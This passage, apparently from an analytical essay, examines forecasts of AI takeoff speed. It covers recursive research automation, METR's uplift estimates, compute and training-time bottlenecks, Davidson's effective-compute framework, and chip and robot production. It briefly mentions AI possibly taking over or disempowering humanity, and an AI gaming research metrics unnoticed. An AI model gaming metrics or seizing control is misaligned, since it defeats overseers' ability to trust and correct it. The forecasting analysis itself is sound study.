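The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates the loop over time instead of reducing it to one condition. In it, AI takes over more coding and its research taste improves. Both speed up software progress, which raises effective compute and produces better AI. After AI automates coding, the speed of takeoff depends mainly on how much research taste improves with each doubling of effective compute, compared with how quickly ideas get harder to find. This is the same balance that r describes. With parameters chosen by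 Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the model gave a 38% chance that better research taste alone would make each doubling faster than the last.

The group's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. The December 2025 model predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, largely because the group expected less help from AI before that point. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kwa's simpler version of the model, which METR published in February, has eight parameters and predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

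By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead preferred to forecast from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They subtract 1 from the uplift, so that no speedup counts as zero, and assume that the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was then 2, that the remainder doubled every five months, and that the Automated Coder would require an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the remainder must grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028. All three also judged that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*.

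### The November 2026 update

Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic changed their minds. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In their August model, the chance of a speedup of at least 1.7 by November 2026 had been less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive in the group. Other forecasters had also expected slower change. In a 2025 METR study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) gave 8%.

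The new forecast focuses on the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone. The group used several simple methods as well as the full model.

| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent rise in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
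| Extending the growth in research uplift per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model of a software intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only simulations with a speedup of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The straight-line forecast of research taste assumes that AI will not speed up progress any further. It gives July or September, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in the parameters. Much of the change in the forecast therefore comes from the faster pace METR had already measured. A reader could reject an intelligence explosion and still get a date in 2027 by assuming that the recent pace continues.

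Extrapolating labour uplift gives the latest date. Lifland and colleagues think an exponential curve may be too cautious, but also that employees may exaggerate how much AI helps them. Extrapolating Anthropic's automation figures also leaves out any further speedup from automation.

The method based on Epoch's index extrapolates the quantity that Cunningham and colleagues estimate at about 9% per point, but assumes that it keeps rising. The resulting date is December 2027 if employees' reports of past uplift are accurate. If AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, the rise has been steeper and the date moves to July. Davidson's toy model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if software improvements alone can sustain an explosion, which is the main point in dispute.

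The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods use data from Anthropic, several depend on the same recent burst of progress, and two use the same employees' reports. If Anthropic's recent pace turns out to be temporary, most of the dates will be too early.

The full model gives the earliest date because it includes further automation and because of which simulations survive the filter. In a typical surviving simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, mentioned in the August update, give this some support. In them, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste, though only on tasks with checkable answers. When the group also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the model predicted slower progress, because that requirement implied slower growth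 between May and November than in most of the surviving simulations.

Filtering this way is reasonable if the real world resembles one of the model's simulations. But with Kokotajlo's parameters, fewer than 4% of simulations would pass. If the model is missing something, these may be the runs in which extreme parameter values compensated for the omission, and their predictions for 2027 would depend on those values. The February date therefore deserves less weight than the simpler forecasts.

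Lifland and colleagues have not settled why their model was wrong. They consider changing its parameters and its structure, but describe the analysis as highly preliminary and draw no strong conclusions. Under their model, the measured result had less than a 4% chance, but the measurement is uncertain enough that we should doubt it as well as the model. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's progress was only about 1.3 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of that smaller increase, its own contribution would be a speedup of about 1.2, which would have been much less surprising under the model.

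In the update, all the forecasters now think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI progress substantially. They give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives before 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also reports that Christiano, who defended gradual takeoff in 2018, now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

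The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, gives a reason for caution. Naam also compared its task lengths with those inside OpenAI and Google, and the scenario's were more than 110 times as long at an 80% success rate. A forecast can be right about the speed of research and wrong about tasks of this kind, but anyone using it to predict the automation of all office work needs it to be right about both.

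Tadepalli (2026) makes a related objection to the 35–65% estimate in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. The AI Futures Model treats the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to AI that beats experts at nearly everything as more AI research. People who expect that step to take a long time usually think it depends on something else, such as collecting data in other fields. METR studied the automation of AI research, so its report gives them no reason to change their minds. The evidence for a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence for Top-Expert-Dominating AI by the end of that year.

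## What could hold the feedback loop back

In the simplest version of the feedback loop, twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. But a company that doubled its AI researchers overnight would still have the same number of chips for their experiments. Training a new model would take as long as before, and some decisions would still have to wait for a person. Any of these limits could slow the loop or stop it from accelerating, depending on how severe it is.

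### Computing power for experiments

If AI multiplies research labour a hundredfold and the company gets no new chips, each unit of labour has a hundredth as much computing power to work with. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily labour can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula from economics:

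research effort = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here K is experiment compute, L is research labour and γ is the weight on compute. The formula is a kind of average of K and L. When σ is large, the average leans towards the more plentiful input, so extra labour makes up for scarce chips. When σ is close to zero, it leans towards the scarcer input, so extra labour achieves almost nothing if chips are scarce. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), which Cotra used with equal weights.

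The table starts with one unit of each input, weights them equally and keeps compute fixed.

| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with 10,000 times the labour | Highest possible effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | No limit |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 11 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Any σ below 1 puts a ceiling on research effort, but the ceiling can be high. At σ = 0.9, it is a 512-fold increase, which would hardly constrain the first years of a takeoff. At σ = 0.5, research effort can at most double, and a company gets nearly all of that gain from its first hundredfold increase in labour.

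Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, software can't improve explosively on fixed chips unless it would have done so with a constant number of human researchers. They find it fairly implausible that it would have. If σ is above 1, explosive improvement requires r to exceed 1, the familiar condition. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, r has to exceed 2.

They tried to estimate σ from how companies spend money. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily substitute compute for labour will buy much more compute per employee. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations. Using the raw amount of compute, they got a σ of 2.58. They then assumed that research depends on the number of experiments close in size to the leading models, which cost more as those models grow. This gave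 a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. With equal weights and fixed compute, a hundredfold rise in labour would multiply research effort by about 35 at a σ of 2.58 and leave it unchanged at a σ of zero.

The results differ because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Throughout, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If progress depends on the number of calculations, they were shifting their spending towards an input that was becoming cheaper, which suggests that it can replace labour. If progress depends on near-frontier experiments instead, the input was becoming more expensive and companies still spent a growing share on it, which suggests that nothing can replace it.

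There is a good argument against each estimate. If the plain compute version were right, accounting for the size of the leading models should not have changed σ, but it changed σ enormously. The version with large experiments, however, relies more on the worst data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption, and they concede that the estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments used 90% of research and development compute and final training runs only 10%. If the assumed ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, it would matter little, but an error that changed over time could change σ a great deal.

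The data also come from a period when people did the research. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, note that experts disagree widely about how much a huge increase in AI labour would speed up progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute. The trial would be much cheaper to run with AI labour than with hired people.

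Better judgement could also get more research out of the same chips. Someone who can predict how a method will work in a large model from a test at a thousandth of the scale can run a thousand such tests with the compute of one full-scale test. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures this kind of skill as a multiplier on compute, so a researcher who matches an expert's score with half the experiment compute has twice the expert's taste. On eight tasks typical of AI research, models designed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the models interpreted the results. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 2.3 times the best human attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.4). A run cost about a thirtieth as much as a human expert's.

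That multiplier has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the models' final scores on the same tasks show no such speedup, so the acceleration may partly come from how scores are converted into compute. The evidence that AI now designs these experiments at least as well as experts is stronger than the evidence that it is improving explosively.

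Some software progress may depend on increasing compute. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few methods that work better in larger training runs. Suppose a method halves the compute needed for a small model and cuts it tenfold for a huge one. As a company scales up from the small model to the huge one, its measured efficiency rises fivefold without anyone discovering anything new. With a fixed number of chips, the company would lose this source of progress, however many AI researchers it had. But earlier analyses also underestimated total software progress. Correcting that makes an explosion look more likely, so the net effect is unclear.

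### The time it takes to train a model

Eth and Davidson treat training time as the other main obstacle to a software intelligence explosion, because each new generation could take months to train. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether retraining would prevent any acceleration in progress.

The time each generation of AI takes to produce holds progress back less if each generation brings a larger improvement. In recent years, training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year and software efficiency about threefold, so effective compute has grown about 13.5-fold a year. If each generation took four months and quadrupled effective compute through better software alone, a year's three generations would multiply it by 64, which is about 1.6 years of progress at the recent rate. If each generation took one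 month and brought the same improvement, a year would bring more than six years of progress.

Companies can use some of their software gains to shorten training. If new methods halve the compute a model needs, the same chips can train it in half the time. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have made both training runs and experiments more efficient in the past, so both could keep getting faster. But a gain used to shorten training doesn't also improve the model. To both halve training time and double effective compute, a company needs a fourfold gain.

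Feedback loops of very different lengths run at the same time. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, improving the main training run takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades. The fastest loops probably run out of improvements soon if the model stays the same. The essay suggests that an explosion could begin with growth at human speed and accelerate as generations get shorter. Once they can't get any shorter, growth would be exponential but still very fast, until it approached a ceiling. A minimum training time would therefore stop the growth rate from rising, but it wouldn't return progress to its old pace.

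### Ceilings and missing data

Diminishing returns are already part of r. A ceiling is a stricter limit, because no further improvement is possible beyond it. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on chips. If kernels run at 50% efficiency, further work can at most double their efficiency. AI is probably best at this kind of optimisation, because a computer can check the result immediately. AI's early contributions could therefore produce a spurt of progress that soon fades.

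*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* makes a broader version of this argument. Current AI is very good at exploiting an existing approach but may be much worse at inventing the next one, and returns tend to diminish within any one approach. The essay also gives the obvious reply that sufficiently capable AI might invent the next approach itself.

Nobody knows how far away the ceilings are. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, guess there is about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in under a year, but only about a 20% chance of more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent rate, which includes growth in compute, although in their scenario all the progress comes from software.

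New approaches also start without examples in the training data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that this slows every step by roughly the same proportion, so each step can still be faster than the one before. Three successive steps that would have taken 6, 5 and 4 months would take 9, 7.5 and 6 months if each took 50% longer. The argument works if AI can generate the missing examples itself. If each step needs three additional months of real-world data collection, the steps take 9, 8 and 7 months, and no later step can take less than three months.

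### Work that stays with people

If people do 5% of a process at their usual speed, the process can become at most 20 times faster, even if AI does the remainder instantly. If people do 20%, the limit is five times. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that taste, creativity and bureaucracy could make up the part AI doesn't speed up. A twentyfold speedup would still fit two decades of research into a year, and the part left to people may shrink as AI improves or companies reorganise their work.

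The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives a reason to expect human work to keep limiting the pace of progress, even if AI automates every task on a list. People can hand a task to AI once they understand it well enough to specify it, which leaves them with the work between tasks that is hard to formalise. He cites software engineering as a precedent. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. Researchers who rely on the same few models may also end up with similar ideas, so collective progress could speed up less than individual output.

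Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, gives a definition that accounts for this hidden work. AI research is fully automated if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. In every major sector of the economy so far, removing all the people would have stopped production. No company will run the full test, but one could let AI run a small research programme alone for a month and compare it with a similar programme that has staff. This comparison would be more informative than the share of tasks that AI leads, which doesn't count the work between tasks.

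### Can AI learn research judgement?

The most important work left to people may be judging which results matter. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI will soon learn to do this too. He argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI research gives unusually clear feedback, because a company can measure whether a method makes training cheaper or models smarter without understanding why it works.

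Patel's main evidence is mathematics. In 2024 AI could barely solve high-school competition problems, and in autumn 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. There is still little evidence that AI can open up profound new fields, which mathematicians care about more than settling long lists of conjectures. AI companies have the opposite priorities, because they would gain enormously from a persistent search through combinations of known ideas, even if it produced no new theory. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models, published in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, and its central idea, attention, was already familiar by then. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

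One weakness of the comparison with mathematics is that a proof is either right or wrong, whereas a training method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and a model with better scores may not be more useful. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) represents these problems with two quantities. Transfer is the share of a small-scale gain that remains at full scale, and validity is how well the measured gain reflects what the company wants. Suppose a method raises a small model's scores by 10%. If transfer is 60%, the large model's scores rise by 6%. If validity is 50%, the large model is 3% more useful.

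AI can learn from experience to judge whether small-scale results will transfer, because each large training run shows whether they held up. It is harder to learn to judge whether a metric is valid, since people may need months of real use to find out, and a model can game the metric in ways they don't notice.

ronbodkin's calculation adapts the AI Futures Project's November forecast, in which AI's research taste improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. In the main scenario, judgement about transfer improves at that rate, but judgement about validity improves by only 0.5 standard deviations. AI then surpasses top experts at virtually all tasks in February 2029. If both kinds of judgement improve by 3 standard deviations, this happens in June 2027.

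A sixfold difference in how fast AI learns therefore moves the date by only 20 months, because the rates are per year of progress at the 2025 pace, not per calendar year. If progress runs at four times that pace, judgement about validity improves by 2 standard deviations in a calendar year instead of 0.5. Poor validity wastes much of what AI achieves elsewhere, but the remaining gains still speed up the whole process, including the improvement of validity. The 0.5 figure is an unmeasured assumption, so the model is better evidence of how much depends on that figure than of when the milestone will arrive.

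Recent tests show a gap of the kind ronbodkin assumes. In TasteVal, where experiments produce scores, the best model beat the experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a less measurable kind of judgement by having experienced researchers compare proposals for AI safety research. The study kept 92 pairs for which the researchers felt strongly about their choice. Another researcher would agree with an estimated 77% of these choices, while Claude Fable 5 agreed with 60% and guessing would have achieved 50%. But AI companies may need this kind of judgement less to make training cheaper, and a single result can't show how quickly AI will catch up.

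### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Naam (2026), in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, and expects very rapid progress compared with nearly any other technology. But he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

One of Naam's main arguments is that progress has kept its pace only because companies put exponentially more resources into it. If staff kept tripling every year, the upper end of recent growth, a company with 5,000 people would need 1.2 million after five years. Staff growth must slow well before then, and AI will have to make up the difference just to maintain the pace of progress. AI could therefore do more and more of the research without progress speeding up. Naam also argues that real research is much harder than benchmarks, that ideas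 keep getting harder to find, and that AI's most impressive numbers bring sharply diminishing returns.

Naam cites the model by Cunningham and colleagues for the strength of the loop. Using a labour uplift of four, which they considered too high, they found that the loop was too weak by a factor of less than two. The table shows how many times stronger the loop would have to be with different uplifts, keeping their other figures the same. The last column assumes that compute matters as much as labour and has not grown because of AI.

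| Labour uplift | If only labour matters | If labour and compute matter equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (low end of METR's survey) | 7.3 | 15 |
| 2.5 (Kwa) | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff) | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 10 (Cotra) | 1.1 | 2.1 |

Kwa's moderate estimate and an equal weight for compute therefore give a result at the lower end of Naam's range. The bottom row somewhat overstates the loop's strength, because Cotra's estimate is for more capable models than the ones in this calculation.

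METR's November report is the best reply to Naam. If the loop had to be five to ten times stronger, its current strength would be 0.1 to 0.2, and a loop that weak would speed up software progress by only 11–25% in the long run. METR's central figures imply that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. Naam's range fits only the low end of METR's estimates, where AI makes progress about 1.2 times as fast. Naam could reply that adopting AI agents gives a one-off boost that can speed up progress for a while even if the loop is weak.

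The loop may also be getting stronger, as Cunningham and colleagues think. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because returns may be quite different later. This weakens Naam's forecast and confident forecasts of an explosion equally, but it weakens his description of the present less. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be the next to do so. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) similarly expects real self-improvement to bring a year or more of rapid progress but no fast takeoff.

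### What to watch in 2027

In a debate that Patel hosted in November, Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave about 20%. Neither thought this was a huge difference, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Their predictions for 2027 differ much more. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

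Repeating METR's assessment could give earlier signs. If the loop is strong and getting stronger, Anthropic's progress should be well above twice its old pace by late 2027, even without faster growth in compute. If Naam is right, the pace should stay near its current level or fall as one-off gains fade. A result between 2 and 2.5 times the old pace would leave the question open, because METR's margins of error were wide.

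The most useful comparison for tracking models' judgement is between TasteVal and TASTE. If models pass the human level of 77% on TASTE by mid-2027, they are learning hard-to-check judgement quickly, and ronbodkin's slower scenario becomes less likely. If they keep improving on TasteVal but stay near 60% on TASTE, his distinction matters, and 2029 becomes more plausible than 2027.

Companies could test the compute bottleneck directly by giving some teams ten times as much AI labour on the same chips. If labour and compute are weighted equally, research effort would rise about 4.3-fold if the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 2, 3.2-fold if it is 1, and only 1.8-fold if it is 0.5. Companies could also publish how long their main training runs and later reinforcement learning take, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* recommends. If those times stop falling, progress can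 keep accelerating only if each generation improves by more than the last.

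## Computing power, physical production and deliberate slowdowns

Better software is only one way to raise effective compute. Companies can also buy more chips, and chip makers can sell better ones. Davidson's framework of 2023 is the standard account of how these drivers combine. It treats takeoff as a distance that AI developers cross at some speed:

length of takeoff = effective FLOP gap ÷ growth in effective compute

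In his summary for Open Philanthropy, where he then worked, Davidson guesses that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. He thinks any multiple from 10 to 100 million is plausible.

The effective compute in the largest training run is software efficiency multiplied by computation per dollar multiplied by dollars spent. Because the three multiply, their growth rates in orders per year add up:

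growth in effective compute = growth in software efficiency + growth in hardware price-performance + growth in spending

Suppose software improves by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year (about 3.2-fold), price-performance by 0.15 and spending by 0.5. The total is 1.15 orders a year, so a gap of four orders takes about 3.5 years to cross. If AI then triples the pace of software progress, the total rises to 2.15 and the crossing takes about 1.9 years. Takeoff is less than twice as fast because price-performance and spending still grow at their old rates.

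Davidson's full simulation lets all three terms change during takeoff. With his best-guess inputs, crossing the gap would take about 12 years if progress came only from growth in human investment. AI that helps with research and enlarges the economy cuts this to about five years. When he allows for uncertainty in every input, the median is about three years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5.

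### Current growth rates

Two of the three terms are fairly well measured. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year and the cost of training leading models grows 3.5-fold. Multiplying these rates gives the roughly fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch has measured since 2020, although Epoch has little data on the leading companies' unpublished training runs after early 2025.

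The growth rate of software efficiency is much less certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites two- to sixfold growth a year. In February, Epoch AI published a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses threefold, multiplies it by 1.5 for hardware and 2.5 for investment, and rounds the result down to tenfold growth in effective compute a year.

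The table combines fivefold growth in training compute with different rates of software progress.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Years to cross a gap of 1 order | 4 orders | 8 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 3-fold | 0.9 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| 10-fold | 0.6 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| 50-fold | 0.4 | 1.7 | 3.3 |

Takeoff is 2.4 times as fast at the top of Epoch's interval as at the bottom. Its length varies by a factor of eight across Davidson's range for the gap, so the gap is the more important unknown.

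### Evidence for the size of the gap

The *Takeoff speeds report* rates each line of evidence from 1 to 5 for how much weight it deserves.

| Evidence | Gap it suggests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Computation needed for AI that can do everything | Below about 12 orders | 5 |
| Limits of the AI of 2022 | Narrows the upper bound to about 9 orders | 3 |
| Variation in training needed across different tasks | About 5 orders | 4 |
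| Improvement with more training within one field | About 5 orders | 3 |
| Some tasks need much longer practice runs | More than 5 orders | 2 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |
| Brain size and ability in animals and people | About 2 to 3 orders | 2 to 3 |

The estimate in the fifth row, for example, is based on how long a model must work before it gets feedback on its performance. A month is about five orders of magnitude longer than ten seconds.

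Differences in how much training tasks require are the evidence most directly relevant to the gap. Extrapolations from the GPT series of language models suggested that AI would need four to five orders of magnitude more training to master the last benchmark in a set than to master the first. Davidson reduced this to three orders of magnitude because training methods had improved, then added two because jobs vary more than benchmarks do.

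The difficulty of automating only part of a job, by contrast, would make takeoff more abrupt. Suppose all work consists of 100 basic tasks, each job uses 90 of them, and rearranging a job around AI is worthwhile only once AI can do 80 of those 90. If AI masters the tasks in random order, it needs about 89 of the 100 before it takes over any part of a typical job, and nearly all 100 to take over the whole job. A small increase in ability would then take AI from doing almost no work to doing all of it.

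One reviewer objected to how Davidson combined the evidence. According to *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the gap is the distance between the economically useful task that is easiest for AI and the one that is hardest. Evidence from within one field can miss this distance. The range from amateur to champion at Go, for example, is a poor measure of the gap, since only the best players can make a living from the game. Several of the other estimates are lower bounds, and averaging lower bounds makes no sense. If one argument shows that the gap is at least two orders of magnitude and another that it is at least five, it is at least five. The objection is convincing and points to a slower takeoff than Davidson's median.

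The reviewer also doubted that hardware and software simply multiply, because some methods help more in larger training runs. Later experiments described by Epoch AI support this: the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The terms in Davidson's identity therefore depend on each other, and a slowdown in compute would also slow software progress.

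The reviewer argued for a larger gap, but still thought that some new trick for making models reason might lead within a few years to AI that could do everything. The reasoning models of 2024 were such an advance. They more than doubled the growth rate of Epoch's capabilities index but did not produce AI that could do everything.

### Spending since 2023

Davidson assumed that investors would "wake up" to AI's value and greatly increase their spending. Astral Codex Ten reported that he put this around 2034, which by 2023 already looked much too late. After the wake-up, he expected worldwide spending on computation to double about every three years, and price-performance to initially double at the same rate.

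Both have grown faster than that. Price-performance has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023. The largest cloud companies have raised their capital spending by about 70% a year, which doubles it every 16 months, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the expected total for 2026 at nearly $700 billion. The comparison is rough because Davidson's figure covered all computation, not just AI. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

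We can use Davidson's figures to estimate how far this has moved AI along his scale. In mid-2022, the largest training run used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. He guessed that, with 2020 algorithms, it would take 10^32 FLOP to train AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks and 10^36 to train AI that could do all of them. If training compute has grown fivefold a year since then and software efficiency threefold, the largest run is now equivalent to about 3 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. At those rates, it would reach 10^32 around the end of 2028 and 10^36 in 2032. If software efficiency has grown tenfold a year, the largest run is already close to 10^32 and would reach 10^36 in 2029. The median in Davidson's model was 2043. Our dates assume no further acceleration from AI, but they depend on his two guesses about training requirements, each of which could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

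Spending can't keep growing this fast for long without a much larger economy. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-resourced developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so they could grow faster than the chip industry for a while by taking a larger share. If the top two started with 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's supply tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, fourfold annual growth would require total spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year. Even if it only doubled each year, spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of current world output.

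Borrowing is not yet the main obstacle. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) finds nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. For most of that debt, Google or Broadcom, which both profit from the chips, has promised to cover part of any losses. This works as long as lenders expect revenue to keep rising. If spending on training stopped growing but the other factors kept improving at the same rates, including a threefold software gain each year, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude would take about six years instead of 3.4.

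### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang is a stock of existing chips that a new algorithm could immediately use much more effectively. Such an algorithm can make capability jump without anyone building a new factory.

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100s. The largest known data centre in November 2026 had the equivalent of 1.5 million. A developer whose biggest training run filled that data centre could therefore scale it up at least 13-fold by using all the world's AI chips, which would cover more than a quarter of a gap of four orders of magnitude. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson gives this kind of increase a central role in takeoffs that last less than a year. In practice, a developer would have to outbid everyone already using those chips and spread one training run over many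 sites, so it couldn't achieve most of the 13-fold increase at short notice.

The overhang for running AI is larger, because training a model takes far more computation than running a copy. Astral Codex Ten quotes an example from Davidson in which a company trains a human-level AI for four months with 10^32 FLOP, then uses a tenth of those chips to run it. If each copy needs 10^16 FLOP per second, the company starts with about 100 million AI researchers. If the crucial algorithm arrived two years later and the company's chips had tripled each year, it would start with about 900 million. A late algorithmic breakthrough therefore makes takeoff more abrupt, while an early one leaves developers waiting for chips.

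### Chips, factories and robots

AI can also speed up the production of hardware, but these loops are slower than the software loop.

| What doubles | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Software efficiency, at 3- to 10-fold a year | 4 to 8 months |
| Computing power of new AI chips sold | 9 months |
| Physical output, if AI and robots did all the work | About 1 year |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.7 years |
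| Robots produced | About 3 years |

Chip design looks surprisingly promising, judging by past returns to research. Davidson's fit to historical data suggests that each doubling of cumulative hardware research has doubled price-performance about five times, compared with 1.25 times for software. Cumulative hardware research has grown by around 5% a year, which gives annual price-performance growth of about 28%. If AI multiplied yearly hardware research by ten, the cumulative total would grow by 50% in the first year, and the same formula would give a 7.6-fold improvement in price-performance.

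Better designs don't improve the chips companies already own, so new chips have to be manufactured. Once production starts, a better chip spreads quickly, because when the world's stock of chips triples in a year, two-thirds of it is less than a year old. Davidson also guesses that, without more laboratories and equipment, even unlimited AI labour could increase hardware research at most about 100-fold.

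Growth in chip production comes mostly from higher spending. Spending grows 1.7-fold a year and better chips add a factor of 1.49, which together give the 2.5-fold yearly growth in computing power that Epoch measures. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so a takeoff lasting months would have to run almost entirely on sites finished or under construction when it began.

Robots start from a much lower base. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that precision gears for the joints limit humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output. At a three-year doubling time, manufacturers would take about 15 years to reach that limit, and faster growth requires building new factories first.

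AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* describes Damon Binder's estimate of how fast production could grow after that, which uses the US government's tables of what each industry buys from every other. If machines did all the work, the remaining limit would be how quickly industry could reproduce its own equipment, and Binder finds that physical output would double roughly every year. That speed is plausible for an economy already full of capable robots, but the estimate doesn't cover how long it would take to get there from production of roughly 17,000 humanoids a year. That first stage could easily last longer than the whole software part of takeoff.

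### How quickly people adopt AI

Davidson expects AI to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them in about three years. But if people keep control of AI, he expects it to take about ten years to go from actually doing 20% of economic tasks to doing more than 95%. Computers took decades to affect growth noticeably, workers and firms that AI threatens to replace will resist it, and people will hesitate to let AI make important decisions.

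Adoption also affects capability, since revenue from customers helps pay for the next generation of chips. But a developer that kept its AI in-house for research until progress slowed could then release a far better system all at once. Davidson gives about a 15% chance that AI capable of disempowering humanity arrives before AI adds $3 trillion a year to the economy.

Falling prices increase adoption even if the best models stop improving. Genewein and colleagues calculate that better chips and more efficient software would cut the cost of running a fixed workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. AI's effects on the world could therefore keep growing rapidly for a decade after its abilities levelled off, although competition might push companies towards larger and more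 expensive models.

### Deliberate slowdowns

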